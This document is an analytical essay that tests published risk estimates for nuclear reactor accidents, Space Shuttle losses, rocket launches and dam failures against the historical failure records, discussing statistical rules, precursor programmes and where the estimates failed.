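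A stronger argument is that reactors have become safer over time. American owners and regulators changed their plants extensively after 1979, and American reactors have since run for about 4,300 reactor-years without core damage. That record is consistent with the estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, which predicts 0.2 accidents in that time. By the 3/T rule, it is also consistent with any rate up to about 7 × 10⁻⁴, so it allows for a large improvement but doesn't demonstrate one.

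Siu and colleagues concede that the worldwide figures are "not entirely devoid of value". They think a large gap between the statistics and the PRAs, combined with knowledge of what caused the accidents, should prompt analysts to re-examine their standard modelling practices.

### Old reactors and new designs

Manufacturers claim far lower rates for new designs than owners do for existing plants. Siu and colleagues give a range from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. Raju's test covered three designs: the French EPR from Areva (7.08 × 10⁻⁷), Westinghouse's AP1000 (5.09 × 10⁻⁷), and the Russian VVER reactors at Kudankulam in India (10⁻⁷). Even at the highest of these three rates, only 0.011 accidents would be expected in the 15,247 reactor-years Raju used.

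He would still reject these figures without counting the minor melts. With his flat prior, the probability that the true rate is as low as Areva's figure is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ based on only five accidents and 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ based on three.

These results still depend on how much safer the new designs are than the reactors in the record. Raju allowed for differences between regions. In one example, he assumed that French reactors were twice as safe as the rest of the world's and added France's 1,874 reactor-years without a large release of radioactive material. He calculated a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ that Areva's figure for large releases was right. But the manufacturers claim improvements much larger than a factor of two. Given the observed rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, their figures would require the EPR to be about 200 times as safe as the average reactor so far, and the VVER about 1,400 times.

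Suppose a reader accepts, on engineering grounds, that the EPR is 200 times as safe as the reactors in the record. With three accidents, Raju's formula then gives a probability of about 17% that the EPR's true accident rate is at or below Areva's figure, up from 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ without that assumption. The accidents provide almost no evidence for or against the factor of 200, because they happened at other reactors. Operating experience with the EPR will not settle the matter soon either, since supporting Areva's figure at 95% confidence would take more than four million reactor-years without an accident.

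Accident rates at old reactors therefore cannot by themselves refute an estimate for a new design, but they can give reasons to distrust the method behind it. If PRAs were always too low by the same factor, even a sevenfold correction would leave the EPR at 5 × 10⁻⁶, an excellent result. But a missing scenario adds a fixed amount to the accident rate, however rare the modeled scenarios become. The world's observed rate exceeds the American PRA average by about 9 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose, for illustration, that scenarios missing from the PRAs accounted for this whole gap, and that the new design eliminated 99% of the risk from them. The remaining 9 × 10⁻⁷ would still be larger than Areva's total.

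Some or all of the gap may instead be due to chance or to worse plants outside the United States. Even so, a manufacturer can justify a claim of 10⁻⁷ only if it has found nearly every route to an accident, including those that start outside the plant. The reactor record contains no evidence that analysts can do that.

Raju gives an example from aviation in which a new design's own record was enough to show that the estimate was wrong. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in ten million flight hours. They did so twice in the first 52,000 hours, almost 400 times the predicted rate. Raju picked the case because the estimate failed, so it shows that errors of this size occur but not how common they are.

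### Precursors as a second test

Precursors can better show whether American plants have become safer since 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes two ways of scoring them. When equipment has been broken or unavailable, analysts calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over that period. When an event such as a loss of grid power has disturbed the plant, they calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any other failures at the time. A precursor that scores 10⁻⁴ or more is called "important", and one that scores 10⁻³ or more is called "significant".

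The NRC's usual threshold for counting a disturbance as a precursor is a 10⁻⁶ probability of core damage, but it uses a higher one at some plants. That threshold is the calculated probability of core damage if the plant permanently lost both its feedwater and the condenser that carries away its heat. In March 2024 a transformer failed and caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. Analysts put the probability of core damage at 6 × 10⁻⁶, which was below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the event did not count as a precursor. A loss of grid power at South Texas that July did count, although its probability was only 4 × 10⁻⁶. The number of precursors is therefore a rougher measure than the sum of their probabilities.

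*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes 165 event reports, of which 24 needed detailed analysis and nine proved to be precursors. An inspection finding added a tenth. Six of the ten involved faults in emergency diesel generators or their supporting equipment, and one of these faults counted twice because it affected both reactors at the Susquehanna plant. The ten-year total of 74 precursors is the lowest since the programme began. But the 16 precursors involving generators from 2022 to 2024 equal the highest three-year number on record, and generators are a main defence when the grid fails.

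Summing the precursors' probabilities gives a surprisingly low accident rate. The decade's two important precursors, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk. If each had a probability between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ of leading to an accident, all 74 precursors add up to between 0.0003 and 0.003 expected accidents. Over about 950 reactor-years, that is 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, at least 15 times lower than the American PRA average.

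A sum of precursors includes only disturbances that happened, so it doesn't show that the PRAs are 15 times too pessimistic. If much of a plant's risk comes from an earthquake or flood expected once in several thousand years, most decades will pass without one, and the precursor estimate will usually be too low. One severe event could then raise the estimate many times over.

A longer period reduces this problem. Wheatley and colleagues added up the NRC's probabilities for American precursors from 1980 onwards and estimated other regions' rates from the severity scores in their own database. The table shows the contribution of the major accidents separately. For Japan, that contribution includes the near miss at the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant during the same tsunami.

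| Region | Reactor-years | From major accidents, per reactor-year | From other precursors, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, full record | 4,300 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| United States, from 1980 | 3,440 | 0 | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Northern and Western Europe and Canada | 5,500 | 0 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Japan, South Korea and India | 2,800 | 12.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 2,300 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

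The American rate since 1980, 6 × 10⁻⁵, is close to the PRA average of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Wheatley and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports current American estimates below 10⁻⁴, and perhaps as low as 10⁻⁵ for plants with good safety systems and little exposure to natural hazards. They also find that the rate fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island. That drop supports the NRC's argument about improvement better than the accident count does.

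The agreement is less independent than it looks, because the probabilities assigned to American precursors come from the NRC's own PRA models. Wheatley and colleagues note that about 30% of the more serious American precursors between 2000 and 2010 involved sequences missing from those models. The figures for other regions are much rougher, since they depend on converting each severity score into a probability. Even if the last two rows are right only to an order of magnitude, they are a reason not to apply American estimates elsewhere. Eastern Europe's rate, excluding Chernobyl, is about ten times the American PRA average, and the rate for Japan, South Korea and India, including the 2011 events, is 27 times that average.

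Duffey (2024), in *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety*, estimated a probability of core damage 2 to 200 times higher than in recent licensing PRAs. Most PRAs add up separate initiating events, each with its own frequency. Duffey instead treated floods, fires, storms, earthquakes and cyberattacks alike as ways of losing power, and estimated how often power stays off and cooling fails. The estimate used data from severe power losses at nuclear and other systems, whereas PRAs submitted for licensing use generic equipment failure rates.

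The low end of that range, a factor of two, is well within the uncertainty of any PRA. The high end, a factor of 200, would raise Areva's EPR figure to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, the same as the world's observed rate. Duffey's approach avoids the PRAs' assumption that equipment fails about as often in a disaster as in ordinary service, but it assumes that severe outages at different kinds of system are exchangeable. The NRC's objection could be made more strongly here, because a reactor has backup power and cooling designed for such an outage. Duffey calls the result an order-of-magnitude estimate that is not specific to any design. It supports doubts about the lowest licensing figures but is too coarse to replace them.

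### How severe the accidents were

Analysts have made far fewer predictions about the harm from accidents than about their frequency. Regulators in most countries require PRAs to estimate core damage and large releases, but according to Wheatley and colleagues, only a few analysts, mostly academics, have estimated the consequences.

Predictions of how often core damage leads to a large release can be tested against the accident record. Raju quotes a rule of thumb that large releases are about ten times rarer than core damage, and the EPR and AP1000 figures are close to that, at 11% and 12%. Of the three core damage accidents in the main count, Chernobyl and Fukushima both reached level 7, the top of the international severity scale. If the true share were 10%, the chance of at least two large releases in three accidents would be about 3%. Excluding Chernobyl, whose reactor had no Western-style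 containment, leaves one large release in two accidents, and the chance of at least one would be 19%. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that containment and cooling can fail for the same reason, so the two failures are not independent.

The severity scale is a poor measure of loss. Each level is meant to be about ten times worse than the one below, but near misses cannot score above 3, however close they came to disaster. Wheatley and colleagues point out that an event with a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 accident should score 6. They therefore also estimate the cost of each event in their database, including repairs, replacement electricity, evacuation and lost property.

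Costs have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme cases make up most of the total. The database holds 787 events at power plants, and Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima dominate their combined cost. The average loss is therefore unstable. An average calculated early in 1986 would have left out Chernobyl and Fukushima, which now account for most of the total.

Brookhaven's 1957 estimate of $7 billion in property damage is about $60 billion in 2017 prices. Raju cites an estimate of $200 billion for the economic damage at Fukushima, more than three times as much, although the 1957 figure covered only property. The Brookhaven estimate was therefore within an order of magnitude on cost, but the one-in-a-million probability attached to it now looks far too low, since there have been two level 7 accidents in 21,000 reactor-years, or about one in every 10,000.

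Wheatley and colleagues put the average cost of a core damage accident at about $100 billion. At a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the expected loss is $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Dividing the $200 billion cost of Fukushima alone by the world's 21,000 reactor-years gives almost the same amount. The two figures agree partly because the $100 billion average includes Fukushima.

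Areva's frequency for the EPR lowers the expected loss to about $70,000 a year. Raju argues that reactor suppliers do not believe such numbers themselves. Indian law caps compensation at about 25 billion rupees. At the Kudankulam rate of 10⁻⁷, full cover should cost about 2,500 rupees per reactor-year, yet suppliers refused to accept even part of the liability. Their refusal is weaker evidence than the accident record, because a company may reasonably refuse even a very small risk of a loss that could bankrupt it, particularly if it fears that a future government would ignore the cap.

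## Spaceflight estimates and the loss record

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two orbiters, each with seven people aboard. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, after flame escaped past an O-ring seal in one of the two solid rocket boosters and reached the external fuel tank. *Columbia* broke up during re-entry in 2003 because insulating foam from the tank had punctured the leading edge of a wing during launch. Two losses are few, but they were frequent enough to rule out some of the risk estimates, which ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000 per flight.

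### Estimates before Challenger

The Apollo calculation that turned NASA against quantifying risk was far too pessimistic. It put the chance of a successful Moon mission below 5% (Jones, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*). Six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) explains that the Apollo analysts used a deliberately pessimistic failure rate for each subsystem instead of an average one.

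In 1982 the J. H. Wiggins Company estimated the probability of losing a Shuttle crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the company relied on engineering judgement. A year later Robert Weatherwax of SERA took the same approach but made more use of recorded failures, and got about 1 in 35.

Most of the gap probably came from the boosters. Jones reports that the earliest Shuttle study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters, but NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The Air Force criticised the "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction" and estimated a rate of about 1 in 100 from the boosters' history. NASA's Johnson Space Center used 1 in 100,000 in its own safety analysis, and Paté-Cornell and Dillon found no formal analysis behind that figure. NASA had required its contractors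 to treat the opinions of its own experts as data.

The physicist Richard Feynman investigated these numbers as a member of the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the *Challenger* accident. He wrote in an appendix to its report that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA would expect to lose one Shuttle in 274 years of daily launches. Feynman quoted a February 1985 NASA document which argued that the Shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. He could not tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

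The managers' figure did not come from a PRA, so its failure is weak evidence against the method. It does show that an official number can remain in use without any calculation behind it. The flight record could not have justified the figure either. By the 3/T rule, the 24 safe flights before *Challenger* supported only the claim that the risk was below 1 in 8 per flight.

Engineers had seen hot gas erode the O-rings on missions before the *Challenger* accident. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis by Stan Kaplan, who applied Bayes' theorem to these near misses and showed that NASA could have estimated a much higher probability of failure.

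### Estimates after Challenger

Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA had mainly listed the parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, without estimating how likely each failure was. Its review after the accident expanded the list from 2,369 items to 4,686. A list that long gives managers little help in deciding what to fix. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) called for quantitative measures of risk to supplement these largely qualitative methods.

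NASA needed a PRA to launch the Galileo probe, which carried plutonium. The analysts studied only the ascent and estimated a median risk of 1 in 78. Other pilot studies found failure scenarios that were missing from NASA's lists. They also found that parts in the less critical categories could contribute up to 30% of the total risk, partly because several unreliable backups can be more dangerous than one reliable part with no backup.

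The next estimate, 1 in 131, dates from 1995. A chart in the conference version of Benjamin and colleagues' paper labels it 1985, which would make it a forecast from before the *Challenger* accident, but the longer version gives 1995. *Probabilistic risk assessment of the Space Shuttle*, a contractor's report to NASA by Fragola, Maggio and colleagues, is dated 28 February 1995. Paté-Cornell and Dillon also date the first attempt at a comprehensive Shuttle PRA to 1995 and give its range as 1 in 76 to 1 in 230, which has a logarithmic midpoint of 1 in 132.

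According to Benjamin and colleagues, the 1995 study covered only ascent, entry and landing, and included only the propulsion elements and three systems of the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. It left out most damage from micrometeoroids, which NASA ranked among the largest risks in later PRAs. An unpublished 1998 analysis used a similar method but did not integrate the Shuttle's main elements, and gave a lower risk of 1 in 234.

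NASA's full-scope PRAs came after *Columbia*. In July 2005, shortly before the Shuttle returned to flight, NASA put the risk at about 1 in 100, more than twice its estimate before the accident (Broad 2005, *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100*). In 2006 it presented an estimate of 1 in 67. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, then gave 1 in 85, with a 90% range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. The last version of the PRA gave 1 in 90. Benjamin and colleagues give the range for these PRAs as 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 in their conference chart, but as 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 in their longer paper. The 1 in 161 looks like a misprint, because the 2006 estimate of 1 in 67 fits only the longer paper's range.

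### Testing the estimates against the losses

If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 131, it would have been 28%. This comparison is a fair test of the managers' view, which they held before either accident, but not of the 1995 study. Its analysts already knew about *Challenger*, and NASA had redesigned the boosters since. Only later flights could have shown that the study's estimate was wrong, because anyone in 1995 could have matched the past record by dividing one loss by the 67 flights so far.

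The table therefore compares each estimate made after *Challenger* only with later flights. This includes the engineers' figure, because Feynman collected it after the accident. The table compares the two early contractor estimates with the whole record, because the few flights before them hardly affect the result.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Flights in the test | Losses expected | Losses observed | Chance of at least that many |
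|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, before 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | 135 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.0001% |
| Wiggins, 1982, low end | 1 in 10,000 | 135 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.009% |
| Wiggins, 1982, high end | 1 in 1,000 | 135 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 135 | 3.9 | 2 | 90% |
| Engineers, 1986 | 1 in 100 | 110 | 1.1 | 1 | 67% |
| Limited PRA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 68 | 0.52 | 1 | 41% |
| Limited analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 42 | 0.18 | 1 | 16% |

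The loss record is clearly inconsistent with the managers' figure and Wiggins's whole range, but consistent with any risk from 1 in 35 to 1 in 234. Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35 could only have been too high, but at that rate there would still be a 26% chance of two or fewer losses.

Passing this test, however, is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. One loss in 68 flights is only 1.6 times as likely if the risk was 1 in 131, the 1995 estimate, as it is if the risk was five times higher. The test for the full-scope PRAs is even easier to pass. NASA flew 22 more missions after *Columbia* without a loss, which had a 78% chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 90 and a 70% chance if it was 1 in 61.

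Hamlin and colleagues compared their risk estimate of 1 in 85 with the two losses in the first 129 flights, or about 1 in 65, and concluded that the PRA agreed closely with flight history. This comparison has the flaw described above, because the model already incorporated lessons from both accidents. It also compares the risk of the much-modified Shuttle of 2009 with an average that includes the Shuttle of 1981. NASA soon found that the risks in those two years had been very different.

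### Recalculating the early flights

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the latest PRA and 30 years of flight experience to calculate how dangerous earlier Shuttle flights had been. It started with the Shuttle at the end of the programme, when the mean risk was 1 in 90. Boyer (2017), in the NASA workshop presentation *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, compares the procedure to peeling an onion. The analysts undid the most recent change to the design or operations, recalculated the total risk, and repeated this for each earlier change, going back through 13 changes to the first flight.

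Between NASA's 2006 and 2009 PRAs, the estimated risk from debris hitting the heat shield during ascent fell from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840. Half of the reduction came from less foam being shed, and half from the new ability to inspect and repair the shield in orbit or rescue the crew. With the 2006 debris figure, the total risk in the 2009 PRA would be about 1 in 69 instead of 1 in 85.

This process gave a risk of around 1 in 10 for the first flight. The managers' figure was therefore too low by a factor of about 10,000, Wiggins's by 100 to 1,000, and Weatherwax's by three or four. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes.

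Published versions differ slightly on the earliest flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a *Florida Today* report that gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. Boyer's chart and Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight, followed by 1 in 10. The versions probably differ because the analysts counted different things. The first four flights had ejection seats, which could save the crew but not the vehicle. Hamlin's 2011 abstract refers to the loss of crew and vehicle, while the abstract of *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) refers to the loss of crew alone and lists disabling the seats among the changes that raised the risk. Counting only crew deaths would lower the estimated risk for the flights with seats and produce a rise at the fifth flight, where Benjamin and colleagues' chart marks a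 new step. The gap between 1 in 9 and 1 in 12 is small for a PRA.

The actual record was better than these recalculated risk estimates imply. The *Florida Today* figures add up to 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, but NASA had one. Under those figures, the chance of one loss or none was about 25%. If all 110 later flights had been as safe as the last ones, they would add 1.2 expected losses, for a total of 3.8, compared with the two that occurred. NASA estimated that most of those flights were riskier than that, so the expected total would be higher. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may overstate the early risk. Two losses are too few to tell which explanation is right.

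### Rises and falls in the risk

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps, some of them upwards, rather than in the steady decline many engineers expect as a new machine accumulates flights. The redesign after *Challenger* cut the total risk by about 40%, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 17. Smaller improvements followed over the next decade.

In the late 1990s, a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply foam to the external tank. More foam then came loose and struck the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80%, according to Benjamin and colleagues. The changes after *Columbia* lowered it by about 35%. An upgrade to the main engines also raised the risk unintentionally, and on other occasions NASA knowingly gave up some safety margin for better performance.

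Neither the 1995 study nor the 1998 analysis predicted that the foam problem would grow, because the change came after both or too late to be included. A PRA describes a vehicle at one moment, so an accurate estimate can become wrong when an apparently minor process changes.

Analysts had nevertheless identified debris as a danger to the heat shield. In the early 1990s NASA commissioned a study of the orbiter's heat-shield tiles, after debris had damaged several of them. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the tiles accounted for about 10% of the Shuttle's risk, and that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that share. The analysts traced part of this risk to insulation falling from the external tank. *Columbia*'s fatal damage was to a carbon panel on the wing rather than a tile, but it was also caused by insulation from the tank. In this case the PRA was more useful for ranking hazards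 than for estimating the total risk.

### What a PRA before Challenger would have found

NASA made no full PRA before 1986, so nobody can compare one directly with the losses. Benjamin and colleagues tried to reconstruct what one would have shown. To remove what NASA had learned from the two accidents, they edited Hamlin's model of the early Shuttle, replacing the probabilities of debris strikes during ascent and catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor with the much lower present-day values. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the risk in Hamlin's original model was 1 in 10, about five times the risk in the edited model, which implies that a PRA of the time would have given about 1 in 50. By the 87th flight, in 1997, the ratio had fallen to about three.

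Benjamin and colleagues attribute the gap to unknown and underappreciated risks, NASA's term for risks missing from a PRA or given too little weight in it. They class the risks behind both accidents as underappreciated. Engineers knew before *Challenger* that O-rings could fail in the cold, and before *Columbia* that foam could damage the orbiter. But past successes had made the engineers overconfident, and they had not validated their models of foam damage for all flight conditions.

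The factor of five is a reconstruction, not a measured error, and it assumes that an analyst in 1985 would have given the old booster roughly the failure probability of the redesigned one. Some would have, and NASA's experts were far more optimistic than that. But Weatherwax had already estimated a failure probability of 1 in 35 from past booster failures, and an analyst who took the O-ring erosion as seriously as Kaplan later did would have estimated a higher one. Benjamin also edited only the two scenarios that caused accidents and left the others as they were in the modern PRA, although an analyst in 1985 might have overestimated or underestimated those too.

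Even so, a PRA estimate of 1 in 50 would have been 2,000 times closer to the recalculated risk than the managers' figure was. Managers using it would have expected a loss within a few years at their planned flight rate.

### New rockets

Uncrewed rockets fail often enough to show how risk changes with experience. Between 1957 and 1999, launchers worldwide failed 390 times in 4,378 attempts, or about 9%. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems from that period. Among the systems with at least five launches, 28% of the first five launches failed. Across all launches of the 19 systems, about 7% failed, roughly a quarter of the early rate.

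Researchers separated the early excess risk of three long-running rockets from the risk that remained. They estimated the failure rate from the number of launches it took to reach ten failures. Atlas, for instance, had its first ten failures within 19 flights, a rate of 53%. They treated the steep early decline in the failure rate as the removal of unknown and underappreciated risks, and the slower decline afterwards as the reduction of known ones.

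| Rocket | First launch | Failures in first five launches | Failures in all launches to 1999 | Initial risk ÷ initial known risk | Initial known risk ÷ mature risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | 1957 | 3 | 88 of 1,573 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Atlas | 1958 | 3 | 39 of 297 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Delta | 1960 | 1 | 14 of 271 | 1 | 1.7 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the total improvement, a factor of 20 for Soyuz, about five for Atlas and less than two for Delta. Benjamin and colleagues link the differences to haste and new technology. Soviet engineers developed Soyuz under extreme time pressure, and American engineers built Atlas under somewhat less. Delta's designers started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches, so Delta started well partly because many early failures had already happened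 on Thor.

Nobody made PRAs of these rockets at the time. The "known" risk is a level read off the failure curve, and the factors of 10, 3 and 1 measure how much each rocket improved, not the error in an analyst's estimate. Other researchers who used different methods on the same data got noticeably different initial failure rates. Cross and Vesely make the link with PRA in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, which reports that new launchers have failed much more often on early flights than PRAs predicted, because analysts typically model a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already found and fixed. Such a PRA may still be accurate by the hundredth flight.

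Benjamin and colleagues fitted a curve in which the total risk halves about every 40 flights, for both the Shuttle and the three rockets. Such a curve can approximate Hamlin's steps without explaining what caused them. Boyer notes that the Shuttle's risk fell only after something had failed and NASA had fixed it. Forty uneventful flights of a new vehicle would therefore not halve its risk if they revealed nothing to repair. The Shuttle's first 24 flights had almost no effect on its risk.

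### Crewed spacecraft since the Shuttle

NASA now sets numerical limits on the risk to crews before a vehicle flies. For commercial missions to the International Space Station, it capped the probability of losing the crew at 1 in 270. In 2020 NASA estimated this risk at 1 in 276 for the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule, just within the limit. The capsule's rocket, Falcon 9, had already flown many times without a crew, which exposed many of its early faults before it carried people.

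By early 2026 Crew Dragon had carried people about 20 times without a death. The chance of such a record is 93% if the estimate is right and 70% if the true risk is five times higher, the size of error Benjamin inferred for the early Shuttle. The flights so far therefore provide little evidence about which is true.

Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, has much less flight experience. Its Space Launch System rocket uses engines and boosters derived from the Shuttle's, which should remove some early faults, as Thor's history did for Delta. But the combination of rocket and Orion capsule is new, and NASA plans to fly it rarely. Earlier launchers halved their risk in 40 flights, which would take four decades at one flight a year. In 2014 NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that the actual risk, especially on early flights, "could be significantly higher than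 the calculated or 'advertised' risk", and it asked NASA to keep a margin between the PRA result and the minimum acceptable level of safety.

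## Dam estimates and the failure record

Dams fail often enough for analysts to measure the failure rate directly, whereas the world's power reactors have had only a handful of core damage accidents. *Uncertainty Analysis for Large Dam Failure Frequencies Based on Historical Data*, by Ferrante, Bensi and Mitman, reports 139 failures in 512,745 dam-years among American dams at least 40 feet (12 metres) high and completed since 1900. That is a rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ per dam-year. With 139 failures, chance alone makes the rate uncertain by less than 20%.

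Gaps in the records add more uncertainty than chance does. About 55 of the failed dams had no known completion date, and Ferrante and colleagues first assumed that each had failed as soon as it was finished. When they instead assumed that each had lasted 19.5 years, the overall rate fell only to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, but the rate for dams completed between 1980 and 2006 fell from 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

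### Age and era

Dupuis, de Melo and Rix (2023), in *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States*, used a wider count that included small dams and every recorded uncontrolled release of water. They estimated 2,694 failures in 5.6 million dam-years, or 4.8 per 10,000 dam-years, after adding 6% for old failures missing from the records.

| Group | Dam-years | Failures | Failures per 10,000 dam-years |
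|---|---|---|---|
| Age 0–5 years | 452,584 | 829 | 18.3 |
| Age 5–10 | 451,014 | 310 | 6.9 |
| Age 10–20 | 886,601 | 316 | 3.6 |
| Age 20–50 | 2,327,418 | 613 | 2.6 |
| Age 50–100 | 1,286,753 | 548 | 4.3 |
| Age 100–200 | 224,142 | 136 | 6.1 |
| Completed before 1920 | 1,018,081 | 1,223 | 12.0 |
| Completed 1920–1950 | 1,166,655 | 508 | 4.4 |
| Completed 1950–1970 | 2,291,867 | 440 | 1.9 |
| Completed 1970–1990 | 916,653 | 254 | 2.8 |
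| Completed after 1990 | 235,258 | 337 | 14.4 |

A dam is most likely to fail in its first five years, when the rate is seven times that of dams aged 20 to 50. The rate rises again later only among earthfill and rockfill dams. Dupuis and colleagues attribute the high rate for dams completed after 1990 mainly to more diligent reporting. These dams are also young, and at the age-specific rates in the table, dams of any era would average about nine failures per 10,000 dam-years over their first 16 years. The high rate therefore probably does not mean that engineers have become worse at building dams.

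Pooling old and new dams can therefore make an accurate PRA look too optimistic or too pessimistic. The overall failure rate is almost twice the rate for dams aged 20 to 50, so an accurate PRA of a typical 40-year-old dam would look too optimistic. The rate for a dam about to be filled is nearly four times the overall rate. Dams completed before 1920 have failed at 2.5 times the overall rate, and those completed between 1950 and 1970 at 40% of it.

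Ferrante and colleagues tried to estimate the failure rate of mature dams by leaving out failures in the first eight years. That lowered their rate to between 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per dam-year, depending on how they treated the missing dates. They did not remove the matching years of operation, so these figures are about a fifth too low. Even so, one or two failures per 10,000 dam-years is a reasonable benchmark for a large dam that has survived its early years.

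### How a team reaches its figures

Until the 1970s, engineers judged a dam safe or unsafe by checking it against fixed standards, such as whether its spillway could pass a specified flood. In 1976 Teton Dam in Idaho failed and killed 11 people. It belonged to the US Bureau of Reclamation, which builds and runs dams in the western states. In 1985 J. Lawrence Von Thun, a Reclamation engineer, calculated how often dams of each type, height and age had failed. The agency then began to study how each of its dams could fail.

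*Independent External Peer Review of the Risk Policies and Methodologies* (France, Baecher and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that dam engineers call potential failure modes analysis. Specialists and a facilitator read the design, construction and monitoring records. They list every way they can think of that the dam could lose its reservoir, then drop those that seem impossible, extremely unlikely or harmless. For each remaining failure mode, they write down what makes it more or less likely.

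In the 1990s Reclamation began turning these lists into PRAs. An event tree for internal erosion, in which seeping water carries soil out of an embankment, might cover whether a leak starts, whether a filter stops it, whether it widens into a pipe and whether operators notice in time. Analysts take the frequency of high water and earthquakes largely from data, which also contain errors. They rely mostly on expert judgment for the dam's response, because every dam has a different foundation and geotechnical engineers have no agreed physical model of internal erosion. Dam analysts have no failure data for a particular seam of shale comparable to the data reactor analysts have on how often a type of pump fails to start.

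France and colleagues recommend checking these judgments against history. They take a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴ a year for modern, well-engineered dams and attribute about 40% of failures to internal erosion, which gives a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year. A team's estimates for internal erosion should average roughly this rate, and a team whose figures differ should be able to explain why. France and colleagues warn that experts easily become overconfident that "this case is different".

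### Reclamation's comparison of 1998

Reclamation made such a check soon after its first PRAs. *Comparison of Failure Modes From Risk Assessment and Historical Data* (Tatalovich, 1998) compared assessments of 16 Reclamation dams with Von Thun's record of dams in the western United States, which lists 99 failures in 296,919 dam-years. The record also includes 124 "accidents", which threatened a dam without releasing its reservoir. The table gives Tatalovich's results as annual rates, with ratios calculated from his figures.

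| Failure mode | Historical accidents | Historical failures | Average assessed failure rate | Number of estimates | Assessed ÷ historical failures | Same ratio without Deadwood Dam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtopping | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Foundation | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 17 | 71 | 0.75 |
| Piping (internal erosion) | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
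| Sliding | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Structural | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 | 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Spillway | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Earthquake | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 | 27 | 0.87 |

On average, the teams greatly overestimated foundation and earthquake failures and underestimated overtopping, piping and sliding. Both large overestimates are due to Deadwood, a concrete arch dam in Idaho completed in 1931, which accounts for 99% of the foundation average and 97% of the earthquake average. Without it, both averages fall slightly below the historical rate. Tatalovich also found the assessments "relatively close" to history once he removed the outliers.

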